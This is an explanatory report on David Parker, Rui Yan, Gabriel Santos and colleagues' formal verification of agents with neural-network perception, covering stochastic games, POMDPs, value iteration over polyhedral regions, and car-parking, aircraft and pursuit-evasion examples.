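# David Parker and colleagues on stochastic games with neural perception

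## Why verify agents that see through neural networks

David Parker is a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check that a system behaves as it should, and leads the development of PRISM, a software tool for systems that involve chance. He created PRISM as part of his doctoral thesis, and it was first officially released in 2001. In 2024 Parker, Marta Kwiatkowska and Gethin Norman won a Test-of-Time award for the tool from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. Since 2022 they have worked with Rui Yan and Gabriel Santos on a harder kind of system, an agent that perceives a continuous world through a trained neural network and then has to act, often against an opponent. One example is a car that relies on a network to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

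The underlying method is probabilistic model checking. An engineer describes a system as a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) introduces the subject with a typical requirement, P≥0.999 [F≤20 goal], which means that the system reaches its goal within 20 time steps with probability at least 0.999. The model checker can decide whether this holds, compute the probability, or find the choices of action that maximize it.

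Simulation samples some of the possible runs, whereas model checking covers all of them. Parker's example is the procedure by which two Bluetooth devices find each other while hopping among 32 frequencies. The analysis covered 17,179,869,184 initial configurations and exposed flaws in a simpler pen-and-paper calculation. The result is a guarantee about the model, and Parker notes that it applies to the real device only as far as the model is accurate. He also notes that the models are mostly finite-state and fully known. The work on neural perception drops the assumption of a finite state space, and his more recent work on robustness no longer requires the probabilities to be known exactly.

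### Games, strategies and beliefs

In a stochastic game, several agents choose actions and the next state is random, with probabilities that depend on those actions. For example, when two cyclists meet at a narrow, icy bridge, each brakes or rides on, and whether they collide depends on both choices and on whether the tyres grip. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, handles such models. In one study Parker describes, the players were households sharing a small electricity grid, under a protocol that used random delays to spread demand. The analysis showed that a household could gain by ignoring the protocol, and that a simple penalty reversed the incentive.

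The cyclists choose at the same moment, so their game is concurrent. In a turn-based model, one cyclist would see the other's choice first, which might give an opponent more information than any real opponent has. Parker gives a stock-market example in which the turn-based version was too pessimistic for this reason.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss, as in a penalty kick. Suppose the kicker scores with probability 0.9 if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, 0.5 if both go left and 0.7 if both go right. A kicker who always shoots right scores with probability 0.7 once the goalkeeper notices. A kicker who randomly shoots left a third of the time scores with probability of about 0.77 whichever way the goalkeeper dives. A strategy is a rule that maps what a player has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The second kicker's strategy is random,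 and players in concurrent games often need strategies of this kind.

To compare strategies over a long run of play, the models need a single number for each run. They use the discounted reward

$$Y=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $a_k$ the players' joint action, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.9$, a payment of 100 counts as 100 today, 90 after one step and 81 after two. The value function gives, for each state, the expected discounted reward under optimal play.

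Value iteration computes that function by repeated one-step updates. Suppose a lawnmower starts with probability ½ at each pull of the cord, and starting it is worth 10. One pull is then worth 5 on average, and a failed pull leaves the owner where he began, one step later. With $\beta=0.9$, the update is therefore $V_{t+1}=5+0.45\,V_t$. Starting from a guess of 0, the estimates are 5, 7.25, 8.26 and so on, approaching the true value of 9.09.

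With two players, each update has to settle a small game as well. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use an update which, in slightly simplified notation, reads

$$V_{t+1}(s)=\max_{u_1}\min_{u_2}\sum_{a_1,a_2}u_1(a_1)\,u_2(a_2)\Big[r(s,a_1,a_2)+\beta\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a_1,a_2)(s')\,V_t(s')\Big].$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' probabilities over their actions, and $\delta$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The expression in square brackets is one entry in a table like the one for the penalty kick, and equals the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Finding the value of the table requires solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for every state in every round. Parker says this is the main bottleneck for concurrent games, though PRISM-games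 can handle about three million states.

All of this assumes that the players know what state they are in. A model with one agent who knows the state is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the agent has to infer the state from observations, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Someone looking for lost keys faces a small POMDP. The keys' location is the hidden state, searching a place is an action, and finding the keys or not is the observation. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states. The searcher might start with probabilities of 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the hall and 0.2 for the car. If a thorough search of the kitchen finds nothing, Bayes' rule changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The belief sums up everything the agent has seen and done, so an optimal strategy can depend on it alone. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only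 three places to look.

In his tutorial, Parker says an advantage of temporal logic is that it yields meaningful quantities, such as the probability of an event, unlike ad hoc reward structures with discounting. Yet the neuro-symbolic models with the strongest results optimise a discounted reward. For partially observed models, the reason is computability. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), Yan, Santos and colleagues note that the undiscounted problem is undecidable even for finite POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Optimising a discounted reward gives an expected score whose meaning depends on the rewards the modeller chose, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.999 in the opening example.

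### A network to perceive, explicit rules to decide

All the models use neural networks only for perception. The world has a continuous state, such as the exact positions of two vehicles. A trained classifier maps that state to a percept, one of finitely many labels, which the agent stores. The agent's local state, such as its speed or chosen parking space, changes by explicit probabilistic rules, and an algorithm computes the strategy.

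In each step, the agent chooses an action, its local state changes according to the rules, and the environment moves to a new continuous state. The classifier then maps the new state to the next percept. In the pedestrian case, the label is "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The rules use only this label, never the pedestrian's actual position. The model therefore includes the classifier's errors, and the analysis applies to the network as trained. Because there are finitely many labels, the classifier also divides the continuous space into finitely many regions, which the algorithms can work with. For networks with the common ReLU activation function, these regions are polyhedra.

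In his July 2025 tutorial, Parker gives two reasons for separating neural perception from decision making: "simpler than end-to-end neural control problem; aids explainability". He used the same words in his 2023 keynote, *Multi-Agent Verification & Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*. Yan and colleagues explain the first reason in their 2022 paper. An end-to-end network, which maps the state of the world straight to an action, must combine object detection with decision making, so it needs a complicated structure and many weights. Leaving the decisions to conventional methods can simplify training and allow a smaller network.

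Parker argues for both benefits in the talks but does not measure either. The claim about explainability is concrete, since one can compute which inputs lead to which percept and read the rules that follow. This does not explain why training put a boundary where it did. The split also loses information because the classifier passes on only its top label, so an agent cannot tell a confident "unlikely" from a marginal one. In the POMDP paper, Yan and colleagues concede that deterministic perception with discrete outputs is limiting, but defend it as a good match for tasks such as object detection.

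Parker had already tried verifying neural networks that make decisions. *Publications* lists three of his papers from 2020 to 2022 on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to choose actions. He wrote all three with Edoardo Bacci, and one also with Mirco Giacobbe. By his summary, the first steps of that work dealt with a single agent that had a fixed policy, in a system that was deterministic apart from control faults. The method combined polyhedra with probabilistic model checking to compute a conservative approximation of where the network could steer the system within a limited number of steps, and from that an upper bound on the probability of failure for each region of starting states. The work used a pendulum as a benchmark.

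An engineer can use that analysis to find out how badly a finished controller might do. In the neuro-symbolic games, by contrast, only the perception is fixed in advance, so the algorithm has to find a good strategy for the agent and, in the zero-sum case, account for the worst that an opponent could do to it.

### The papers

Yan, Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska wrote four of the five papers in the series. Xiaoming Duan replaces Norman as co-author on the other, which is about equilibria.

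- **NS-CSG, 2022.** The neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game has two agents, each with its own perception network. Yan and colleagues released the paper in February 2022, and the journal *Information and Computation* published it in October 2024. They solve the zero-sum game under full observation: a strategy may depend on the whole state, even though the agents have percepts.
- **Equilibria, 2022.** Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, let the agents have distinct goals that need not conflict, over a fixed number of steps. The paper appeared at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, in August 2022.
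- **NS-POMDP, 2023.** In the point-based paper of June 2023, Yan and colleagues drop the opponent and also drop full observation, so that a single agent must act on its percepts. Parker's publication list gives no venue for it.
- **One-sided NS-POSG, 2023.** Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, bring the opponent back and let it see everything, while the first agent still has only its network. The preprint dates from October 2023 and the paper appeared at the FM symposium on formal methods in September 2024.
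- **Online strategies, 2024.** Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception*, compute each agent's next move during play, with one linear program per agent per stage and bounds prepared beforehand. The paper appeared at L4DC, a conference on learning and control, in July 2024.

Parker's talks lag somewhat behind this sequence. The 2025 tutorial covers only the fully observed game and still lists partial observability first among the open challenges, although the papers on one-sided partial observability were already out.

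### Parker's work since 2024

The publication list has fourteen entries for 2025 and 2026, and none of their titles mentions neural perception. The most prominent theme is robust verification. *Talks & Tutorials* includes a December 2025 keynote on the subject among Parker's selected talks. In the 2025 tutorial, he explains the idea with coins. A fair coin is random, however much anyone studies it. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, the result is fixed, but someone who hasn't looked at the coin doesn't know what it will be. This second kind of uncertainty, known as epistemic uncertainty, affects any model whose probabilities come from limited data.

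*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, TACAS 2026) extends the idea to games. The aim is to guarantee, for example, that a drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 95%, whatever other aircraft do. With an ordinary concurrent game, such a guarantee holds only if every transition probability is exactly right. He and Parker replace each probability with an interval and add a player called nature, who picks the least favourable values within the intervals. In a zero-sum game, nature sides with the opponent, so the problem reduces to an ordinary two-player game, and their implementation in PRISM-games runs about as fast as it does without the intervals. Games in which players have separate goals are harder, because a robust equilibrium has to remain an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities, and there may be none even when each choice on its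 own has one.

The newest paper in this line, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, written for the QEST conference of September 2026), keeps the intervals narrow by using the fact that unknown probabilities often share a cause. In its example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. A command gets through with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the $v$'s are known and depend on the rover's position, and the $\theta$'s are the channels' unknown reliabilities. The usual approach estimates a separate interval for each position. Schnitzer and colleagues turn every interval into a constraint on the same two reliabilities and keep only the values that satisfy all of them, so data from one position improves the estimate at another. On established benchmarks, this gave substantially tighter estimates than separate intervals.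 The coupling makes the exact problem NP-hard in general, so they solve a series of looser approximations, each of which still gives a valid guarantee.

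## Car parking and aircraft avoidance: value iteration over a network's regions

A car drives around a square area, 4 units by 4, looking for its parking spot. A small neural network maps the car's coordinates to one of 16 cells, which are meant to form a regular 4×4 grid. The car's strategy is based only on these outputs. The car can move up, down, left or right, and it may park when the network's output matches the cell the network assigns to the spot. Yan and colleagues use this example throughout the POMDP paper.

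They trained a network with one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons on randomly generated data. To find the label the network assigns to each point of the area, they computed its exact preimage, which consists of 62 polygons, or about four per label. The borders of these polygons do not match the intended grid.

### Why the regions are polygons

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With two coordinates as inputs, this sum equals zero along a straight line, so the 14 neurons give at most 14 lines across the area. Within each region between the lines, every neuron stays either on or off, and the network's 16 scores are linear functions of the coordinates. The border between the points where one label scores higher and those where another does is therefore also straight, and the points that receive a given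 label form polygons. With three inputs, as in the aircraft case below, they form polyhedra. Smooth activation functions generally give curved borders, so the method would need a piecewise-linear approximation of the network.

A network's learned borders cut through the squares of a regular grid, so treating each square as a single state is easier but inaccurate. Suppose a network should separate two cells at 2 but has learned to separate them at 2.2. A model built on the intended grid gives a car at 2.1 the wrong percept, and the resulting strategy is based on the intended border rather than the learned one. A finer grid reduces the error but needs more states, eight times as many if the spacing is halved with three continuous variables. Yan and colleagues add that their algorithm needs all the states in a region to share a percept, which an arbitrary grid does not ensure.

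### Updating a whole region at once

Even the exact polygons are too coarse for value iteration. Two cars may be in the same reported cell and make the same move, yet end up in different cells. Each round therefore has to divide the regions further, as Yan and colleagues explain in the journal version of the paper on concurrent games.

An example invented for this report shows how. A robot moves along a corridor from 0 to 3. Its network divides the corridor into three cells, with learned borders at 1.1 and 2.2. The only action moves the robot right by 1, stopping at the end wall. Each step that begins in the third cell earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.8.

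Starting from an estimate of zero, the first update gives 10 on [2.2, 3] and 0 elsewhere. The second update of the middle cell, [1.1, 2.2), then goes as follows:

1. **Image.** Move the whole cell one step. It lands on [2.1, 3], since any point past 2 stops at the wall.
2. **Split.** Cut the image wherever the percept or the current estimate changes. Both change at 2.2, which leaves [2.1, 2.2) and [2.2, 3].
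3. **Preimage.** Trace each piece back to where it came from. The middle cell now consists of [1.1, 1.2) and [1.2, 2.2).
4. **Product.** If the move has several possible outcomes, each produces its own division of the cell, and the algorithm takes all their intersections, along with any borders at which the reward changes. Here there is one outcome, so nothing changes.

Computing the value at one point in each piece is now enough. From [1.2, 2.2) the robot reaches the third cell, so the value on that piece is 0.8 × 10 = 8. From [1.1, 1.2) it does not, so the value there is 0. In the third cell the value is 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. The new estimate is 18 on [2.2, 3], 8 on [1.2, 2.2) and 0 below 1.2.

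To see why the product step is needed, suppose the robot has a 0.2 probability of slipping and moving only half a unit. A robot that slips still reaches the third cell if it starts at 1.7 or beyond, so the middle cell needs a second cut at 1.7. The values become 0 on [1.1, 1.2), 6.4 on [1.2, 1.7) and 8 on [1.7, 2.2). The parking model also needs the product step, because a car that moves left or right also drifts upwards with probability 0.2.

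In higher dimensions, the algorithm does all this with lists of linear inequalities. If a region is the set of points with $Wx+c\ge 0$, and a move takes $x$ to $Dx+d$, then the points that land in the region are those with

$$WDx+(Wd+c)\ge 0.$$

This is again a list of linear inequalities, so polyhedra remain polyhedra. To intersect two regions, the algorithm simply joins their lists.

### Two cars that see everything

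The concurrent game adds a second car that tries to crash into the first and keep it from parking. The first car gets 1,000 for each step in which it appears to be at its chosen spot and the other car appears to be elsewhere, 500 if both appear to be there, and −1,000 for a crash before it arrives. The cars count as crashed when the classifier puts them in the same cell. If both cars are heading for the same one of the two parking spots and the second car is nearer, the first may also switch to the other spot, with probability 0.5.

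Both cars know the exact positions, so they don't need beliefs. Yan and colleagues divide the regions, then pick one state in each and solve its matrix game, a table like the one for the penalty kick. One state is enough because the table is the same throughout the region.

They also describe a form of policy iteration, which improves the players' strategies directly. It lets the second player's choice depend on the probabilities the first player has selected. This separates the maximisation from the minimisation, so the algorithm can evaluate and improve each player's strategy in turn without solving matrix games. They prove that it converges if the algorithm keeps returning to all four operations, evaluation and improvement for each player. Its computations should be less demanding than those of value iteration, but it is harder to implement, and their experiment uses only value iteration.

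That experiment took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, with a discount factor of 0.6. For each of the first car's two possible parking choices, the final partition was the product of two 8×8 grids, one for each car's position. That makes 8,192 regions in all, each with a matrix game to solve in every round. The grids are 8×8 because the cars move half a unit at a time, which splits each unit square in half in both directions. Further half-unit moves map this finer grid onto itself, so the splitting stops.

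This tidy result depends on the experiment's classifier, a simple regression function whose borders lie exactly on the grid. The paper also describes a trained network with 10 hidden neurons and shows its irregular partition, but the experiment did not use that network. The experiment therefore shows that the game algorithm works on a continuous space, but not how many regions a learned partition would produce.

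Some of the computed moves look odd. In one corner, the first car cannot avoid a crash before reaching its spot, so it moves away to delay the crash, because a later penalty counts for less. Elsewhere, it moves to meet the conditions for switching parking spots. Both moves make sense under the model's rewards and rules, though a designer might not want either.

Real drivers and pilots rarely want the exact opposite of what others want. In the paper on equilibria, Yan and colleagues therefore look for strategies where no agent gains by deviating alone. They also consider correlated equilibria, in which agents receive recommended actions through a shared signal. Among these equilibria, they seek one with the highest total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps.

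The usual method, backward induction, starts at the last step and picks the best equilibrium at each stage. Yan and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily bad for the game as a whole. Players may cooperate early on because of the threat of a later equilibrium that is worse for everyone, and always choosing the best equilibrium removes that threat. Their alternative fixes the strategies in most of the game tree and repeatedly improves the rest by solving nonlinear programs, so the total reward never falls. Because the tree starts from a single known state, the algorithm can run the network at each state it reaches and needs no polyhedra. The algorithm could improve on the zero-sum strategies for car parking and for a model of two aircraft.

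### One car that sees only labels

In the POMDP, the car has to choose an action based on a belief, which may spread over many points in the same reported cell. The corridor estimate above can value such a belief by averaging over its points, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot is equally likely to be at 1.15 and at 1.5, the belief's estimated value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4.

The estimate is an example of an alpha-function, which gives a value to every state. Each alpha-function corresponds to a plan, and the agent can choose the plan that is best on average for its current belief. If another plan were worth 5 everywhere, the belief above would be worth 5, even though the original plan is better for a robot that is certainly at 1.5. In general, with $\Gamma$ as the set of alpha-functions,

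$$V(s_A,b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\int \alpha(s_A,x)\,b(x)\,dx,$$

where $s_A$ is what the agent can observe (its local state and percept), $x$ is the hidden state of the environment and $b$ is the belief about it.

A computer cannot store an arbitrary function on a continuous space, so Yan and colleagues keep the alpha-functions piecewise constant. Each is then a finite list of regions with one number per region. To ensure that the functions stay piecewise constant after an update, they assume that for any finite partition of the state space there is another finite partition in which all states in the same region have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each region of the original partition. They also require the environment's movement to be a random choice among finitely many piecewise-continuous moves.

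The parking model meets these conditions because every move is a shift and the rewards are constant within regions. A reward that varied smoothly with distance to the spot would violate them, as would normally distributed wind. When the conditions hold, each successive estimate of the value function is certain to need only finitely many regions, but the exact value function, which is the limit of these estimates, may need infinitely many.

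A finite list can still be far too long. An exact update has to consider every action and, for each observable agent state that might follow, every existing alpha-function. The new number is

$$|\Gamma'|=|Act|\,|\Gamma|^{|S_A|}.$$

The car has five actions and 32 agent states, one for each combination of two possible parking spots and 16 percepts. If value iteration starts with one alpha-function, the formula gives 5 after one round and $5^{33}$, or about $10^{23}$, after two.

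Yan and colleagues avoid this with a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which tightens lower and upper bounds by updating them only at selected beliefs. Each update adds at most one alpha-function and divides only the perceived regions to which the belief assigns some probability. The other regions get a trivial lower bound. The partition is therefore refined only where the car might go.

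### Points or regions

A belief also needs a finite description, usually a set of weighted points called particles. Updating them takes little computation because integrals become sums. However, the car's true position may not be among the particles. The network may then output a label that none of the particles would produce, leaving no particles from which to form the updated belief.

Yan and colleagues propose spreading the probability evenly over polygons or polyhedra instead. An update moves each region, cuts it along the network's borders, keeps the parts that fit the new percept and adjusts the weights by volume. This works only if probability that is evenly spread before the movement is still evenly spread within finitely many regions afterwards. The invented corridor doesn't meet this condition, because everything beyond 2 ends up at the single point 3. Region beliefs are also slower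 to update, since the algorithm has to compute images, intersections and volumes.

Yan and colleagues tested robustness by shifting the particles after computing the bounds, which mimics an error in measuring the starting position. They averaged over 100 sampled shifts and used a starting region that covered the original particles. The lower bounds for region beliefs were at least as high as those for particle beliefs in every case. A higher lower bound is closer to the true optimum, so the extra computation gives some protection against errors in the starting position.

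### What the car learned to do

In their experiments, Yan and colleagues gave the car one parking spot and added an obstacle, the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2. The car receives a reward of 1,000 for each step at the spot and a penalty for each step in the obstacle, with a discount factor of 0.8. With a penalty of 5,000, all paths from the three possible starting points avoided the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, the computed strategy could move the car up from all three, which they call possibly unsafe because the car could collide.

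A calculation shows how this can be optimal. Reaching the spot after three moves earns 2,560 and after four moves 2,048, so a delay of one move lowers the score by 512. Suppose that a direct route leads to a collision on the first move from just one of three equally likely starting points. A penalty of 1,000 then lowers the average score by 0.8 × 1,000 / 3, or about 267, which is less than the 512 lost by delaying from all three points. A penalty of 5,000 lowers it by about 1,333, so the detour is better. The algorithm optimises the score correctly in both cases, but the strategy's safety depends on the penalty the modeller chose.

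The larger version has an 8×8 area, 64 percepts, four obstacles and a network with 15 hidden neurons. With a penalty of 1,000, the paths from all three starting points reached the parking spot without a collision. The table compares this version with the smaller one and the aircraft case.

| Case | Starting belief | Time (seconds) | Regions in all alpha-functions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
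| Parking, 4×4, one obstacle | 5 points | 41.9 | 47,719 | 2,047.9990 | 2,048.0000 |
| Parking, 4×4, one obstacle | 1 region | 80.4 | 35,751 | 2,047.9988 | 2,048.0000 |
| Parking, 8×8, four obstacles | 5 points | 1,337 | 547,753 | 343.5970 | 343.5974 |
| Parking, 8×8, four obstacles | 1 region | 2,075 | 550,685 | 343.5964 | 343.5974 |
| Aircraft, 15 actions | 5 points | 357.7 | 30,003 | −0.9874 | 0 |
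| Aircraft, 15 actions | 1 region | 2,419 | 21,102 | −0.6133 | 0 |

The parking bounds are extremely tight. A car that arrives after four moves and stays receives a reward of 2,048, and one that arrives after twelve receives 343.597. The 4×4 runs from five points and from one region gave the same upper bound with and without the obstacle, so avoiding it did not reduce those cars' reward.

The obstacle penalty depends on the car's real position, but the parking reward depends on the network's output. A car that stops just outside the parking cell therefore earns the full 1,000 if the network wrongly classifies its position as inside. This matters for verification because the reward does not penalise this kind of error.

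### Against a finite-state solver

SARSOP is one of the fastest point-based solvers for finite POMDPs. To compare it with their own method, Yan and colleagues took the 4×4 parking case without obstacles and listed every state the car could reach from the initial particles within four or six moves. They solved the two resulting finite models with SARSOP, then shifted the particles, as in the robustness test, and gave each shifted particle the value of the nearest point in the finite model.

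SARSOP was faster because it didn't have to handle polyhedra. The particle version of the new method gave lower bounds at least as high as SARSOP's for small shifts in the car's position. Its updates assign a value to the whole region around a visited point, so a slightly displaced car usually has a sound value already. SARSOP's results depended heavily on how many moves the finite model covered, because the four-move model could miss states where the car earns its reward.

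The test favours the region-based method because it uses points that the finite model never contained. Testing such points is reasonable for a car with imprecise sensors, but the evidence comes from one small example without obstacles.

### Aircraft on a collision course

The aircraft case uses a vertical collision avoidance system, VCAS, which issues an advisory every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". Its inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. VCAS has nine possible advisories and nine networks, each with 16 hidden ReLU neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next.

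In the POMDP, the other aircraft climbs at a constant 30 feet per second. The pilot chooses among 15 vertical accelerations and may ignore the advisory. The model includes the pilot's trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 4, which rises when the pilot complies and may fall otherwise. The only reward is a penalty of 1,000 for being within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude when at most one second remains.

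The movement equations are linear for each chosen acceleration, so polyhedra remain polyhedra. A related system for horizontal avoidance would not work here because its nonlinear movement turns polyhedra into other shapes.

The computed strategies steered the aircraft out of the collision zone, though sometimes narrowly. The numerical bounds are less convincing than those for parking. Yan and colleagues state an accuracy of 0.1, but in seven of their eight aircraft runs the gap between the reported bounds is larger than that. Discounting also makes the bounds hard to read as probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.75, a conflict that remains when time runs out ten steps ahead carries a total discounted penalty of about 225, because the model then stays in that state and repeats the penalty. A lower bound of −0.99 therefore limits the risk of such a conflict to about 0.4%. If the conflict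 is twenty steps ahead, the total penalty is only about 13, and the same bound allows a risk of almost 8%.

Over 20 simulated paths for each starting belief, the pilots in the 15-action model followed either none or a third of the advisories, and average trust was between 1.0 and 1.3. Yan and colleagues say this does not show that the advisories are inadequate. Each advisory suggests only three of the 15 accelerations, many strategies are equally good, and the pilots often descended faster than advised at first and then slowed their descent.

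In the model, neither compliance nor trust affects the reward or the aircraft's movement, so an advisory matters only as a clue to where the other aircraft is. The results therefore show that a pilot who uses the networks as a sensor can avoid the other aircraft, but not that a pilot who obeys their advisories would be safe.

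## Pursuit and evasion: a game against an opponent who sees everything

A pursuer tries to catch an evader in a square, 3 units on each side, divided into nine cells. The evader knows both players' exact positions. The pursuer never observes the evader, and it perceives its own position through a neural network that maps its coordinates to one of the nine cells. Yan and colleagues use this game to test the one-sided NS-POSG, which combines an opponent, as in the two-car game, with limited perception, as in the single-car example. The game is a continuous version of a grid game from *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020), and Yan and colleagues' algorithm also builds on that paper's method for finite games.

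### One round of play

A one-sided NS-POSG consists of two agents and an environment. The partially informed agent has a finite set of local states, a finite set of percepts, a perception function $obs_1$ and a rule $\delta_1$ for changing its local state. The fully informed agent is defined only by a set of actions. The environment has a continuous state $s_E$ and a transition rule $\delta_E$, which allows finitely many next states for each pair of actions. Once both agents have chosen their actions, the two rules operate independently, so the probability $\delta$ of a next state is the probability of its local state under $\delta_1$ times the probability of its environment state under $\delta_E$. The perception function then determines the new percept from the new local and environment states.

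In the pursuit game, $s_E$ is the pair of positions and the local state has no effect. The pursuer can move in eight directions and the evader in four, one unit at a time along each axis, and all moves are deterministic. The pursuer receives a reward of 100 for each step that both players are in the same cell, and the game continues after a capture. This reward depends on the true cells, so the pursuer cannot earn it through a misreading, as a car could in the parking case.

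Suppose the pursuer is at (1.4, 1.6), in the central cell, and the evader is at (2.3, 2.7), in the top right one. They choose their moves simultaneously. The pursuer moves diagonally up and right to (2.4, 2.6), and the evader moves left to (1.3, 2.7). The network then maps (2.4, 2.6) to a label, which is "top right" if it classifies the position correctly, and the pursuer stores that label. The evader sees the new positions, the label and the pursuer's move, while the pursuer knows only its own move and the label.

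The pursuer cannot tell from the label where the evader went, and in this model it does not even learn of a capture. Its belief therefore depends on an assumption about how the evader plays. If the pursuer knew the evader's position and assumes that the evader goes left with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, its new belief assigns those probabilities to the two resulting positions.

### Why only one player is uncertain

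If both players had limited information, the pursuer would need a belief about the evader's position and another about what the evader believes about the pursuer. The evader's belief would depend on what it thinks the pursuer believes, and so on without end. An evader who sees everything knows the state, so the pursuer doesn't need to reason about the evader's uncertainty. The evader also sees every action and percept on which the pursuer bases its belief, so it can reconstruct that belief. The pursuer's belief about the state is then enough to determine the value of the game.

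In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) address the general case, where both players are partly informed. They convert the game into an equivalent one that HSVI can handle and prove that their solver comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. Their method covers games with a finite horizon, whereas the pursuit game has no last step.

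An evader who sees everything can follow any strategy available to a less informed one, so any score the pursuer can guarantee against a fully informed evader also holds against less informed ones. This guarantee is cautious, because a real evader may be much easier to catch. The pursuer might therefore score above even an upper bound on the value, which limits only what it can guarantee in the worst case.

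This reading comes from security research, where a defender wants a strategy that works against any attacker. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) gave the first algorithm for pursuit games of this type with no time limit. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extended the approach to one-sided games in general, including patrolling and search, and closely approximated solutions of games with more than 4,000 states.

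### The value of a belief

A game has a value if the highest score the pursuer can guarantee equals the lowest score the evader can hold the pursuer to. The two scores are always equal in finite discounted games. They may differ when the state space is uncountable, as it is here, so Yan and colleagues restrict their theory to games that have a value.

The game has a value from each starting belief used in their experiments. Each belief contains one or two points, and only finitely many states can follow from these within a given number of steps. A game that stops after that number of steps is therefore finite and has a value. Because of discounting, the payoffs after a late enough stopping point are arbitrarily small, so the full game has a value too. Beliefs spread over whole regions still need the assumption.

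The value function satisfies an update like the one for fully observed games, with beliefs in place of states:

$$[TV](s_1,b)=\max_{u_1}\min_{u_2}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\beta\sum_{a_1,s_1'}P(a_1,s_1')\,V(s_1',b')\Big\}.$$

The pursuer chooses one set of action probabilities, $u_1$. The evader knows the current state, so its choice, $u_2$, contains a separate set of probabilities for every state. The sum is over the pursuer's possible actions and percepts, and each combination leads to a next belief $b'$. Both the probabilities $P$ and the next belief depend on $u_2$.

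This is awkward to compute, since the evader's choice is a function on a continuous space. Following Horák and colleagues' result for finite games, Yan and colleagues prove that a simpler update gives the same answer when $V$ is the largest average over a set $\Gamma$ of alpha-functions. The pursuer picks its action probabilities and also, for each combination of its own move $a_1$ and next observable state $s_1'$, a continuation $\alpha^{a_1,s_1'}$, which is a weighted mixture of alpha-functions. Once these are fixed, an evader in state $s$ who plays $a_2$ leaves the pursuer with

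$$f_{a_2}(s)=\sum_{a_1}u_1(a_1)\Big[r(s,a_1,a_2)+\beta\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a_1,a_2)(s')\,\alpha^{a_1,s_1'}(s')\Big].$$

The evader takes the action with the smallest $f_{a_2}(s)$ in its current state. The value of the belief is the average of these minima when the pursuer chooses the best probabilities and continuations. The evader no longer has to randomise in this calculation, and the pursuer's next belief no longer appears in it.

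A small invented game shows the idea. An evader is at the left or right end of a row of three cells, with probability ½ each. It can stay or step into the middle, while the pursuer searches one cell and earns 90 for finding it. The game lasts one round. If the pursuer searches the cells with probabilities $q_1,q_2,q_3$, an evader at the left end compares $q_1$ with $q_2$ and goes where a search is less likely. One at the right end compares $q_3$ with $q_2$. The pursuer's problem is a linear program:

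$$\text{maximise } \tfrac12v_1+\tfrac12v_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_1\le 90q_1,\;\; v_1\le 90q_2,\;\; v_3\le 90q_2,\;\; v_3\le 90q_3,$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. The best plan searches each cell with probability ⅓ and earns 30. If the pursuer knew that the evader was at the left end, it would split its searches between the left and middle cells and earn 45.

Knowing more helps the pursuer here and can never hurt. Mathematically, the value function is convex, meaning that the value of a mixed belief is at most the average of the values of its parts. Yan and colleagues prove that the value function is convex and continuous for the whole class of games, and the algorithm relies on both properties.

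### Narrowing the bounds

Exact value iteration would produce exponentially many alpha-functions, so Yan and colleagues use HSVI here as well. The updates are harder this time because each one requires solving a small game against an opponent whose strategy affects the next belief.

To compute the lower bound, the algorithm averages each alpha-function found so far, weighted by the pursuer's belief about where the evader is, and takes the largest average. In the three-cell game, searching everywhere equally gives an alpha-function worth 30 at either end. Splitting the searches between left and middle gives one worth 45 at the left end and 0 at the right. If the pursuer thinks the evader is at the left end with probability 0.75 and at the right end with probability 0.25, the averages are 30 and 33.75, so the lower bound is 33.75.

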